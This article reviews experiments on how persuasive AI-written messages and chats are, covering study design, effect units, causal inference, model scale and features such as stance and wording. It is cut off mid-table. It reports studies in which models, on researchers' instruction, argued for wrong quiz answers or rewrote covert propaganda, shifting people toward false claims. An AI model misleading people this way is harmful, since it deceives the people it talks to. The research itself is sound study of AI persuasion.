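# What makes AI-generated messages persuasive, and which model properties predict it

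## How a persuasive effect is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's opinions through a single written message or a back-and-forth argument. Some texts and some models change opinions more than others. Researchers want to know which features of the text, such as its length or the number of facts in it, and which properties of the model, such as its size or how its developer trained it, predict the size of the change. Most of what they know comes from randomised experiments on paid survey participants.

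Definitions of persuasion differ. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines influence as any way of changing what someone believes or does, and persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could, in principle, resist. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. It classes deception as manipulation through false beliefs. Some writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, but research on AI mostly uses it broadly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) also uses the broad sense, but adds that persuasion must be intentional. Whether a language model can intend anything is disputed. Most experiments avoid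 the question because a researcher instructs the model to argue for a position on an issue, so the intention can be the researcher's.

Manipulation is easier to define than to identify. A model might quote only true statistics but select the ones that favour its side, and Jones and Bergen give this selective use of facts as a case where no clear line separates manipulation from other persuasion. Opinion scores don't help identify manipulation, because an eight-point shift looks the same whether a sound argument or an invented figure produced it. Researchers who want to distinguish the two have to check the text separately.

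### The standard experiment

Researchers recruit adults, usually through an online platform such as Prolific. Each participant reads a statement about some issue and marks agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns participants at random to a persuasive text or conversation, or to a control group that gets no persuasion. Afterwards everyone rates the same statement again. The researchers average the final ratings within each group and subtract:

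persuasive effect = average final opinion of the persuaded group − average final opinion of the control group

With enough people, random assignment makes the treatment and control groups nearly alike in age, party and stubbornness, so a difference in their ratings too large to be chance must come from the treatment. Comparing people's ratings before and after they read the text would be a weaker test, because some people change their answers when asked a second time, whatever happened in between. The control group's answers change in this way too, so subtracting its result from the treatment group's removes the effect of asking twice.

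Control groups differ between studies. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 42,357 people in the UK took part nearly 77,000 times in total, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Comparing against a neutral chat also excludes from the measured effect whatever effect talking to a machine has by itself.

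Dropouts can bias the measured effect. If a pushy chatbot drives away people who disagree with it, those who remain will look persuaded. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assigning them to conditions, with some sign that the losses were uneven across conditions. They re-ran the analysis treating every dropout as someone whose opinion had not changed, and the main results held.

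These experiments pay people to sit through the persuasion, a limit that no such check removes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that the experiments measure how far opinion moves once a persuasive conversation happens, not how often one would happen in ordinary life. Some studies ask people how persuasive they find a text instead of measuring opinion change. These ratings are easier to collect but may overstate the text's real influence.

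### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Studies report effects in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. In an invented experiment with three groups of 1,000 people, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, which measures how widely they spread around the average.

| Group | Average final opinion (0–100) | Effect in percentage points | Effect in standard deviations |
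|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | | |
| Text A | 58 | 8 | 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 |
| Text B | 60 | 10 | 10 ÷ 25 = 0.40 |

Text A moves people by 8 percentage points and text B moves them by 10. B's advantage can be reported as 2 percentage points, 25%, or 0.08 standard deviations. The relative figure is the easiest to misread because it depends on the size of A's effect. If A had moved people by only 1 point, a 25% improvement would be a quarter of a point. Standard deviations are useful for comparing studies that use different answer scales.

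With 1,000 people per group, the 95% interval around any difference between two groups is about 2.2 points either way. Text A's 8-point effect is therefore safely above zero, but the 2-point gap between A and B could be due to chance, so this experiment can't show which text was better. Asking for opinions beforehand narrows the interval. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating cuts the unexplained spread from 25 to 15 and the interval to about 1.3 points either way, which is enough to separate B from A. Most of the questions about text features and model properties involve gaps this small, which is why the better experiments need thousands or tens of thousands of participants.

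Velez and colleagues report one effect in several units. In one part of their study, a chatbot argued openly with people about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be about 12 points. They also recast one survey question as a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, and the conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points. "Percentage points" can mean either distance along an opinion scale or the share of people who change sides, so someone who saw the 12 and the 21 in different papers might well mistakenly conclude that one chatbot was almost twice as persuasive as the other.

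### What counts as evidence that a feature matters

Showing that a text persuades is fairly easy with this design, but showing which feature made it persuasive is much harder. Studies offer three kinds of evidence for this: random assignment, correlation and mediation analysis.

The most trustworthy way to test whether a feature makes AI messages persuasive is to assign that feature at random. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suspected that AI models' persuasive advantage comes from the rate at which they produce text, so they randomly assigned some participants to an AI restricted to writing about as briefly and slowly as a human debater. The average reply shrank from 294 words to 55, and the wait for each reply grew from under a second to 92 seconds. The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). Chance differences between participants cannot plausibly explain this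 drop, so the restriction caused it.

But the restriction changed several things together. Replies became shorter and slower, and the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes made the AI lose its 4 points. Studies of text often have this problem. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, not the features within them that they care about, so attributing an effect to one feature requires a further assumption. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates of a feature's effect can be badly biased because the words that express the feature also change other features of the text. For example, a model asked for a more emotional message may also write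 a longer one.

A less demanding method is correlation, in which the researcher measures a feature across many messages, conditions or models and checks whether it rises and falls with the persuasive effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also did this with claims and found that, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a good reason to take claims seriously, but it cannot show that adding claims to a given text would make it more persuasive, because the groups that made more claims could also differ in fluency, speed or skill. Such differences can explain much of a correlation. In an experiment on 24 models, larger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for basics such as staying on topic.

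Some studies combine random assignment with correlation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the model's instructions, then checked whether the instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. Differences in participants' temperament or prior opinions can't explain such a pattern, but the instructions may also have changed the text in other ways that affected persuasion.

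Mediation analysis tries to go further and split an effect into the routes by which it arises. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a quiz while a chat partner pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with money at stake, and the computer chose which at random. People went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9% of the time, a gap of 7.6 points. One possible reason was confident wording, so the team measured how densely each persuader used "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally". The calculation has two steps:

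- Having Claude as the partner raised maximizer density by 0.15.
- Each extra unit of density went with 10.4 points more compliance.

Multiplying the two gives the part of the gap mediated by maximizers, which is about 1.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8), or roughly a fifth of the gap.

The second step is the weak one. The computer assigned the chat partner at random, but nobody assigned the maximizers, so the 10.4 is an ordinary correlation. According to *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), the method requires, roughly, that no hidden factor affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome. Researchers cannot test that assumption directly, even in a randomised experiment, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result.

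Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may stand in for other features of Claude's writing that they did not measure. Later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give that warning some weight. The AI used fewer maximizers than its human rivals but was still more persuasive, and adjusting for confident wording did not shrink its lead. These experiments used political arguments instead of a quiz, and most of the models were newer, so both results could be right in their own settings. A mediation result on its own is probably best treated as a suggestion about what to randomise next.

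### The properties of a model

A similar problem arises when researchers compare models of different sizes. Randomly assigning people to models makes the estimate of each model's persuasive effect trustworthy, but researchers cannot randomly vary the size of a given model. Any link between size and persuasion is therefore a correlation across models, and it is reliable only to the extent that researchers have held everything else fixed.

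A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested models ranging from half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B, from the Chinese company Alibaba) to 405 billion (Llama3-405B, from Meta), as well as several commercial models of unknown size.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that went into training the base model, in floating-point operations, which are single sums or multiplications. It depends on how much text the model trained on as well as on its size. The figures that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues list for open models follow a simple rule:

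training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or a piece of one. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. For Llama3-405B, trained on 15 trillion, it gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, some 5,000 times as many. A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Llama3-8B took about twice as much as Qwen1.5-14B because it trained on nearly four times as much text. The compute figures for commercial models such as GPT-4o are estimates by outsiders.

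Post-training is the training a model receives after the base model has learned to predict text. It includes teaching the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it can include training for persuasion. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o have the same estimated training compute but different post-training. Companies rarely disclose how they post-train their models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size when comparing commercial models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues therefore gave a set of open models identical post-training, so that differences among them would mostly reflect scale.

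### Static messages and conversations

A static message is a single text that the participant reads without replying. A conversation gives the model several turns and lets it answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the two formats using the same model. Participants either read a 200-word message or had a conversation of up to ten turns.

| Model | Effect of static message | Extra effect of conversation | Reported relative gain |
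|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | +2.94 points | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | +3.60 points | 52% |

The figures in the GPT-4o row are not quite consistent. A gain of 2.94 points on a base of 6.1 is 48%, but the reported 41% would require a base of about 7.2. The gain in points is safer to use than the percentage.

Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages moved attitudes, but found no evidence that interacting with the AI persuaded people much more than a single generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who found that conversation was more persuasive, had a far larger sample and could detect a difference of 3 points that a smaller experiment might miss, so their result deserves more weight. It does not show why conversation works better. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so people saw more text and spent more time on the issue, which could have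 contributed to the effect apart from any benefit of having the model respond to them.

If one study finds a 6-point effect from one model's static message and another finds a 9-point effect from a different model's conversation, the format alone could explain the gap. Features of the text may also work differently in the two formats. For example, a conversation has room for dozens of facts, more than a 200-word message can hold.

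### Pooling the studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates in total. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). On the invented scale above, where a standard deviation is 25 points, that is half a point, with an interval from about 1 point worse to 2 points better. On average, the models persuaded about as well as people did, so the small difference does not mean they failed to persuade.

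The estimates vary a lot around the average, and about 76% of that variation is beyond what sampling error would produce. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format (static or interactive) and the domain, such as health or politics, explained the differences. None of these had a significant effect alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies.

That 82% is much less reliable than it sounds, because the combined analysis fits six coefficients to only 12 data points. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitting, or matching the quirks of these particular studies. The coefficients also change considerably between analyses. When tested alone, the older GPT-3 family was less persuasive than the GPT-4 family by 0.06 standard deviations, but in the combined analysis it was more persuasive by 0.22. Static messages were less persuasive than interactive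 ones by 0.05 in one analysis and 0.49 in the other. Given the direct experiments, format and model probably both matter, but this meta-analysis cannot show by how much.

Its pooled average is also dated, because the literature search ended in May 2025 and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested later models in conversation and found them 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

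## Coherence, topical relevance and a clear stance

To change someone's mind about an issue, a message has to be readable, address that issue and argue for the intended side. Recent models nearly always meet these requirements in a short text. Older and smaller models often failed to, which let researchers see how much the requirements matter.

### The 24-model experiment

The main evidence comes from *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which compared short political messages from 24 language models. The experiment ran in April and May 2024 with Americans who each read one static message. Some of the same researchers worked on *The levers of political persuasion*, but this experiment was earlier and separate.

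Twenty-two of the models were open, meaning anyone can download them. They came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon) and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were commercial models among the strongest of the time.

Without post-training, a model asked for an argument may not write one. The researchers therefore instruction-tuned all 22 open models in the same way, using 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good answers from a public dataset. They first removed examples in which the answer was a refusal or mentioned being an AI. They wanted the models to attempt the task, but did not train any of them to be persuasive. In a pilot with 2,325 people, they compared four versions of one Llama 2 model, three tuned on different public datasets and one tuned by Meta. The versions did not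 differ significantly in persuasiveness, so the choice of dataset probably mattered little. The two commercial models kept the post-training their makers had given them.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of 10 positions on US policy, 720 in total. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, adding restrictions at the border and requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. For comparison, the researchers added ten human-written messages, one per issue. An earlier study had already found these persuasive, so they were harder to beat than ordinary human writing. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human ones.

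A computer assigned each of the 25,982 participants to one issue, then gave 75% of them an AI message, 5% a human message and 20% no message. Everyone then answered four questions about their issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages from a model of average size among those tested moved opinion by 5.77 points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48).

### Scoring task completion

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know why some models persuaded better than others, so they gave every message a task completion score from 0 to 3. A message earns one point for each criterion it meets:

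- **Legibility:** its spelling, punctuation and grammar are mostly correct.
- **Topic:** it is mostly about the assigned issue.
- **Stance:** it mostly argues for the assigned side.

Suppose the assigned stance is that the US should abolish the electoral college, the body that formally elects the president. Here are two invented messages, much shorter than the real ones.

Message A: "The electoral college should go. Colleges have become too expensive, and many students leave with debts they will carry for decades. A good college offers small classes and a fair chance to people from every state. Families should visit several before they choose."

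Message B: "The electoral college makes candidates pay attention to small states. Without it, they would campaign in the biggest cities and ignore everyone else. The system has worked for more than two centuries, and the country should keep it."

| Criterion | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | 1 | 1 |
| Topic | 0 | 1 |
| Stance | 0 | 0 |
| **Task completion score** | **1** | **2** |

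Message A opens with the right claim, but most of it is about choosing a university, so it loses the points for topic and stance. Message B scores higher, yet it would probably serve the persuader worse, because any reader it convinces will move away from the persuader's position. The score counts how many requirements a message meets and isn't a forecast of its effect.

Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 200 messages for topic, legibility and stance. Most of the messages came from models of different sizes, and a few were written by people. The two researchers agreed on 581 of 600 judgements (96.8%), and a third settled the rest. GPT-4 then coded the same sample and matched the researchers' codes on 99.5% of messages for topic, 97% for legibility and 91.5% for stance, so the researchers used it to score all 730 messages, including those written by people.

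GPT-4 was least reliable on stance, where it disagreed with the human coders on 17 of the 200 messages. A model's overall score is an average over its 30 messages, so errors at that rate, all in the same direction, would shift it by nearly 0.1. That shift is small on a three-point scale, but not negligible given where the models differ in persuasiveness.

### How the score relates to persuasion

The researchers tested whether the task completion score predicted a model's persuasive effect, alongside message length, readability, variety of vocabulary and the amount of moral and emotional language. Only task completion was a statistically significant predictor. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated effect on opinion, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

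"No estimated effect" does not rule out a small one. Each commercial model had about 2,400 readers, but each of the smallest models had only about 350. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, as in the invented example in the previous section, the 95% interval for one of those small models extends about 2.7 points on either side of the estimate. Fitting a curve through several weak models narrows this somewhat, but an effect of about one point would still be hard to exclude.

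The steep part of the curve is harder to interpret, because models can reach the same average score by failing in different ways. For example, three hypothetical models could each average 2.5 over 30 messages. In this example, a message with full marks moves opinion 8 points in the intended direction, gibberish and messages that take no side have no effect, and a message for the wrong side moves opinion 8 points in the opposite direction.

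| Model | Its 30 messages | Average score | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 with full marks, 5 of gibberish (score 0) | 2.5 | 6.7 points |
| Y | 15 with full marks, 15 on topic but taking no side (score 2) | 2.5 | 4 points |
| Z | 15 with full marks, 15 arguing the wrong side (score 2) | 2.5 | 0 points |

If weak models mostly failed as Z does, their effect would rise from zero to its full size between 2.5 and 3, roughly as it does in the real data. But other mixtures of failures could produce a similar curve, particularly if weak models' better messages were also less convincing. We can't tell from the combined score which of the three criteria was responsible for the effect.

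There is also reason to doubt that the score itself caused the differences. The researchers preregistered their analysis of model size, publishing the plan before they collected data, but added the analysis of message features afterwards. If six unrelated features are tested at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant by luck is about one in four. Luck is not a very likely explanation here, since it would be odd if messages on the wrong topic did persuade people. Still, an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve than a planned one would have been.

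Confounding is the more serious problem, because the scores were not assigned at random. The models that go off topic are usually small, and small models also tend to have less factual knowledge and produce worse arguments. Pythia-70M, the smallest, is an extreme case. The preprint of the same study, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), describes its messages as off-topic and incoherent, and reports that 2.17% of the people assigned to it dropped out, compared with 0.52% overall. That was only eight people, too few to distort the results. Even if Pythia-70M had stayed on topic, its arguments would probably still have been poor.

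In the preprint, the researchers wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models. In the published paper, they more cautiously call it a potential mediator and warn that it might only correlate with another feature they did not measure.

### When one model misses the point

Comparing messages from a single model removes some of this confounding, because the same system wrote them all with the same knowledge. An older experiment allows a rough comparison of this kind. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main claim of each original article, for example that Western sanctions had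 caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a GPT-3 article. A person then read the 18 GPT-3 articles and found that two never made the intended claim. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly different from the 47.4% among people who had read the original propaganda.

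The 2.1-point rise came from only two of the 18 articles. Each article counted equally within its topic, and each topic counted equally, so the figures imply that these two scored about 19 points lower than the other articles on the same topics. That gap is about the same as the average effect of reading a GPT-3 article, 19.1 points, so the articles that failed to make the claim apparently did little or nothing to persuade readers of it.

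This fits the pattern across the 24 models, and differences between models cannot explain it here because GPT-3 wrote all the articles. The evidence is still thin, because Goldstein and colleagues sorted the articles after they were written, and two articles could easily have been weak in other ways too. The outcome measure also favours articles that state the claim outright, because the survey asked about that claim in nearly the same words.

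### Experiments that assign the stance

A stronger test would assign the stance at random. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with AI, in which 1,523 Americans considered one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a computer assigned the participant to a three-minute chat with a model or to no chat. In some chats the model was instructed to argue for or against the proposal. In others the same model was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. A further group talked to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which presented both sides. Everyone then marked their support for or opposition to the proposal.

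The researchers had chosen models whose answers to policy questions leaned left or right on the topic, so each natural chat also had a side the model might be expected to favour. Because the models leaned in both directions, about half of participants would end up on the model's side even if the chats had no influence. After natural chats, 50% did, compared with 60% after chats in which the model had instructions to argue, an adjusted difference of 10.6 percentage points. These points are shares of people choosing a side, not distances along an opinion scale. The natural chats had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, and the balanced ones were statistically indistinguishable from no chat.

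A fluent, on-topic chat that takes no side would score 2 out of 3 on the criteria of the 24-model experiment. Capable models produced such chats here, and the chats had no measurable persuasive effect, which matches the flat part of the earlier curve. This result also makes it less likely that the curve is flat there only because weak models write badly.

However, Aldahoul and colleagues varied whether a model argued for a side, and a model that starts arguing also changes much else in what it writes. It may give more reasons and evidence, all pointing the same way. The experiment shows that the instruction to take a side matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of making a stance clearer in a text that already has one.

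A model without an assigned stance may still take one. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people in the UK give their views on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, which lasted about ten minutes on average, while a control group recorded their own thoughts. The researchers told the model to maintain one position, to maintain the opposite position, or nothing about its position. None of the instructions mentioned persuasion. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the shifts relative to the control group were:

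| Stance given to GPT-4o | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 9.6 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 3.8 points towards "too far" |
| None | 3.7 points towards "not far enough" |

The shift in the last row seems to contradict the null result for natural chats. Most likely, GPT-4o leaned towards one side of this issue without being instructed to, and its lean showed over a long conversation. The models that Aldahoul and colleagues used may have shown less of a lean in three-minute chats about gun control or taxes. If so, persuasion depends on the stance the model expresses, whether or not anyone assigned it.

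The gap between the first two rows also suggests that directness may matter. GPT-4o was less persuasive and less direct when it argued that feminism has gone too far. It hedged in 89% of those conversations, against 56–66% in the other two conditions, and dodged an argument by changing the subject in 55%, against 21–27%. But Frantzi and colleagues assigned the position GPT-4o argued, not how much it hedged, so the hedging may not explain the gap. They acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for the less successful position, and that people may be reluctant to express agreement with it.

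The best randomised evidence on clarity alone comes from older research on messages written by people. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) re-analysed 30 sets of experiments, each comparing two versions of a message. Two of these sets are relevant here.

| Comparison | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion | Range expected in a new study |
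|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion stated or left out | 17 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Arguments explicit or implicit | 18 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between the two versions, or 5 points on the invented scale from the previous section. O'Keefe and Hoeken consider such effects small and suspect that selective publication has inflated them. For comparison, though, an entire AI message moved opinion by about 6 points in the 24-model experiment. The range in the last column matters more to anyone writing a message. Stating the conclusion helps on average, but the range extends well below zero, so leaving the conclusion out could work better in a particular case.

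*Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002), which summarises the same 17 studies, reports no sign that the benefit of a stated conclusion depended on the audience's education or initial position, although educated readers and those who disagree might be expected to prefer drawing their own conclusions.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied how clearly an AI message states its stance, or how closely it keeps to the topic, while holding the rest constant. The evidence that these features matter for AI messages comes from the 24-model correlation, the two stray GPT-3 articles and experiments that changed the stance together with much else. This is enough to conclude that a message without a recognisable side will rarely persuade, but not to estimate how much more persuasive a strong model would be if it stated its side more plainly.

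### Why the score cannot rank current models

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the highest possible task completion score in spring 2024. Today's leading models are much more capable, and none of them is likely to struggle to write 200 coherent words arguing for an assigned side.

A feature can predict differences between models only if the models differ on it. If ten models all score 3, the score predicts the same effect for all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would presumably both get full marks, so any real difference between their static messages in *The levers of political persuasion* must come from something else. The steep rise between 2.5 and 3 doesn't help distinguish models that already score 3, because that is the maximum.

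Unexplained variation in persuasiveness is larger between individual messages than between models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true effects of messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, after allowing for differences between models and issues. The standard deviation between models was about 1 point, after allowing for size. Failed messages from weak models must account for some of the variation between messages, but messages with full marks probably also differ a good deal in their effects.

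The score has reached its ceiling for short written messages, so it no longer separates strong models. GPT-4o can easily write a 200-word argument for an unpopular position. But in the spoken conversations, when it argued that feminism has gone too far, it engaged with the stated reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the opposite side. A score for holding a position and answering objections over many turns might therefore still distinguish current models.

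Such a score would need to treat refusals separately. A model that refuses to argue for a position fails the stance criterion, as does one that misunderstands the request, but a refusal reflects the model's willingness and is weak evidence about its skill. Refusals were not an issue for the two commercial models in the 24-model experiment, which both complied fully with the requests for political messages.

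## Readability, length, emotional tone and confident wording

A message can be coherent, stay on topic and argue the intended side, yet persuade few people. To find out what else matters, researchers have often started with features a computer can count, such as reading difficulty, length and the share of emotional, moral or confident words. These features have predicted persuasion poorly in most tests on AI-written text, although researchers had good reasons to expect each of them to matter. The poor results are partly due to flaws in the measures.

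### How the measures work

Easy text takes less effort to follow, so one might expect it to persuade more people. But difficult text can make its author seem expert, which Liu and colleagues suggest as one reason why people go along with language models. The usual measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Kincaid and colleagues published for the US Navy in 1975. It estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

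grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here are two invented sentences that make the same claim.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Calculation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person with the most votes should win. | 8 | 9 | 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1.125 − 15.59 | 0.8 |
| Whichever candidate receives the greatest number of votes nationally should assume the presidency. | 13 | 27 | 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × 2.077 − 15.59 | 14.0 |

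By this measure, a child in the first year of school could read the plain sentence, while the dense one requires about two years of university. Longer words account for 11 of the 13 grades of difference.

The formula uses only lengths, so shuffling the words of the dense sentence would leave its grade at 14.0. It is also unstable on short texts. Replacing "person" with "individual" raises the plain sentence's grade from 0.8 to 5.2. In chat messages, people often leave out full stops, so a program may treat several sentences as one long one.

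Length is a word count. Longer messages might persuade more because they give readers new information or make them think harder about the issue. Varied vocabulary could also make an author seem more knowledgeable. Researchers usually measure it with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The plain sentence has eight words, but "the" appears twice, so its ratio is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer because common words such as "the" and "of" repeat, so it is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths.

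Jones and Bergen suggest that language models could learn emotional language and rhetoric from the many persuasive texts in their training data. Earlier research linked moral and emotional words to how widely political messages spread on social media, although people can share a message without changing their minds. Researchers measure such language as the share of a text's words that appear on a prepared list. The 24-model experiment used one published list for emotion and another for morality, both built from the judgements of many online workers.

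Counting emotional words from a list ignores context. If the list contains "disaster", then "this would be a disaster" and "this would hardly be a disaster" get the same score. The topic also affects the count, since a message about assisted suicide will probably mention death and pain even if its tone is calm. And a story can move people without using any of the listed words.

### What the null results from 24 models can hide

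In the 24-model experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, task completion was the only feature that significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Length, type-token ratio, Flesch-Kincaid grade, and the shares of moral and emotional language did not. The preprint points out that these null results matter for future models, because if larger models owed their advantage to moral or emotional rhetoric, later ones might become more persuasive by using more of it.

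A null result like this could mean that the features don't matter, or that the messages differed too little to show an effect. The researchers told every model to write about 200 words. Suppose that each extra 100 words added 2 points to a message's effect, and that the models' average lengths ranged from 180 to 220 words. Length would then create a gap of only 0.8 points between the models with the shortest and longest messages, which would be very hard to detect. Tone probably varied little too, because the researchers asked for persuasive arguments, never for especially angry or dry ones, and had tuned 22 of the models on the same examples.

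Errors in the measures make a real relationship harder to detect. If half the variation in an emotion score is random error, the estimated slope will be about half the true one. Averaging over a model's 30 messages removes some of this error, and because every model wrote about the same ten issues, differences between topics mostly cancel out. But messages that failed at the task add noise, since garbled text can have the same reading grade as a good argument. With only 24 models, a correlation in a simple comparison of their averages has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach significance about seven times in ten.

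Effects on different issues can also cancel out. If emotional language added 2 points on assisted suicide and subtracted 2 on pension reform, its average effect across the two issues would be zero, even though it would matter to anyone writing about either. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the average effect of a message in the experiment varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

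The null results are therefore good evidence against large effects that hold on every issue, at least among ordinary 200-word arguments. They can't show what would happen if a model wrote 1,000 words or if someone asked it to frighten the reader.

### Models against paid human persuaders

Conversations vary much more in length and style. In the quiz experiment, first released in May 2025, Liu and colleagues compared the wording of thousands of chats as well as their effects.

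The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans and randomly assigned 888 to be quiz takers and 354 to be persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some questions tested general knowledge, some offered a real answer and an invented one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. One question asked whether the painter Edvard Munch is famous for *The Scream* or for *The Ballet of the Swan*, which does not exist.

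Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help them.

Everyone earned £5, and the 50 most persuasive humans earned a further £10. Human persuaders had about a one-in-seven chance of tripling their pay, which gave them a reason to try, but they were ordinary survey participants with no particular skill in persuasion. The most accurate quiz takers could also earn £10, so believing a false argument could cost them the bonus.

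| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change in correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | +12.2 points | +7.8 points |
| Change in correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

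The last two rows measure persuasion better because they compare quiz takers with people who worked alone, who got 70.2% right. Many of those who chose the right answer after talking to Claude would have chosen it anyway. Claude's advantage over the humans was larger when it argued for a wrong answer, partly because there was more room to lower scores than to raise them.

Claude was about 13 points ahead of the humans on the first question of the quiz, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question. People may have tired of Claude's style, but it seems more likely that they caught it making false arguments and trusted it less afterwards. Compliance fell significantly only when Claude argued for wrong answers, whereas a tiresome style should have reduced compliance for right answers too. Claude's phrasing was more repetitive than the humans'. A later Claude model counted an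 average of 5.3 repetitive patterns per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for the humans.

Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with 559 new participants and DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the types of question both had used. Participants chose the answer DeepSeek argued for 62.6% of the time and the answer the humans argued for 59.3% of the time, which was not a significant difference. DeepSeek did better than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers, with a lead of 6.5 points.

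The chats themselves differed greatly in style.

| Average per question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
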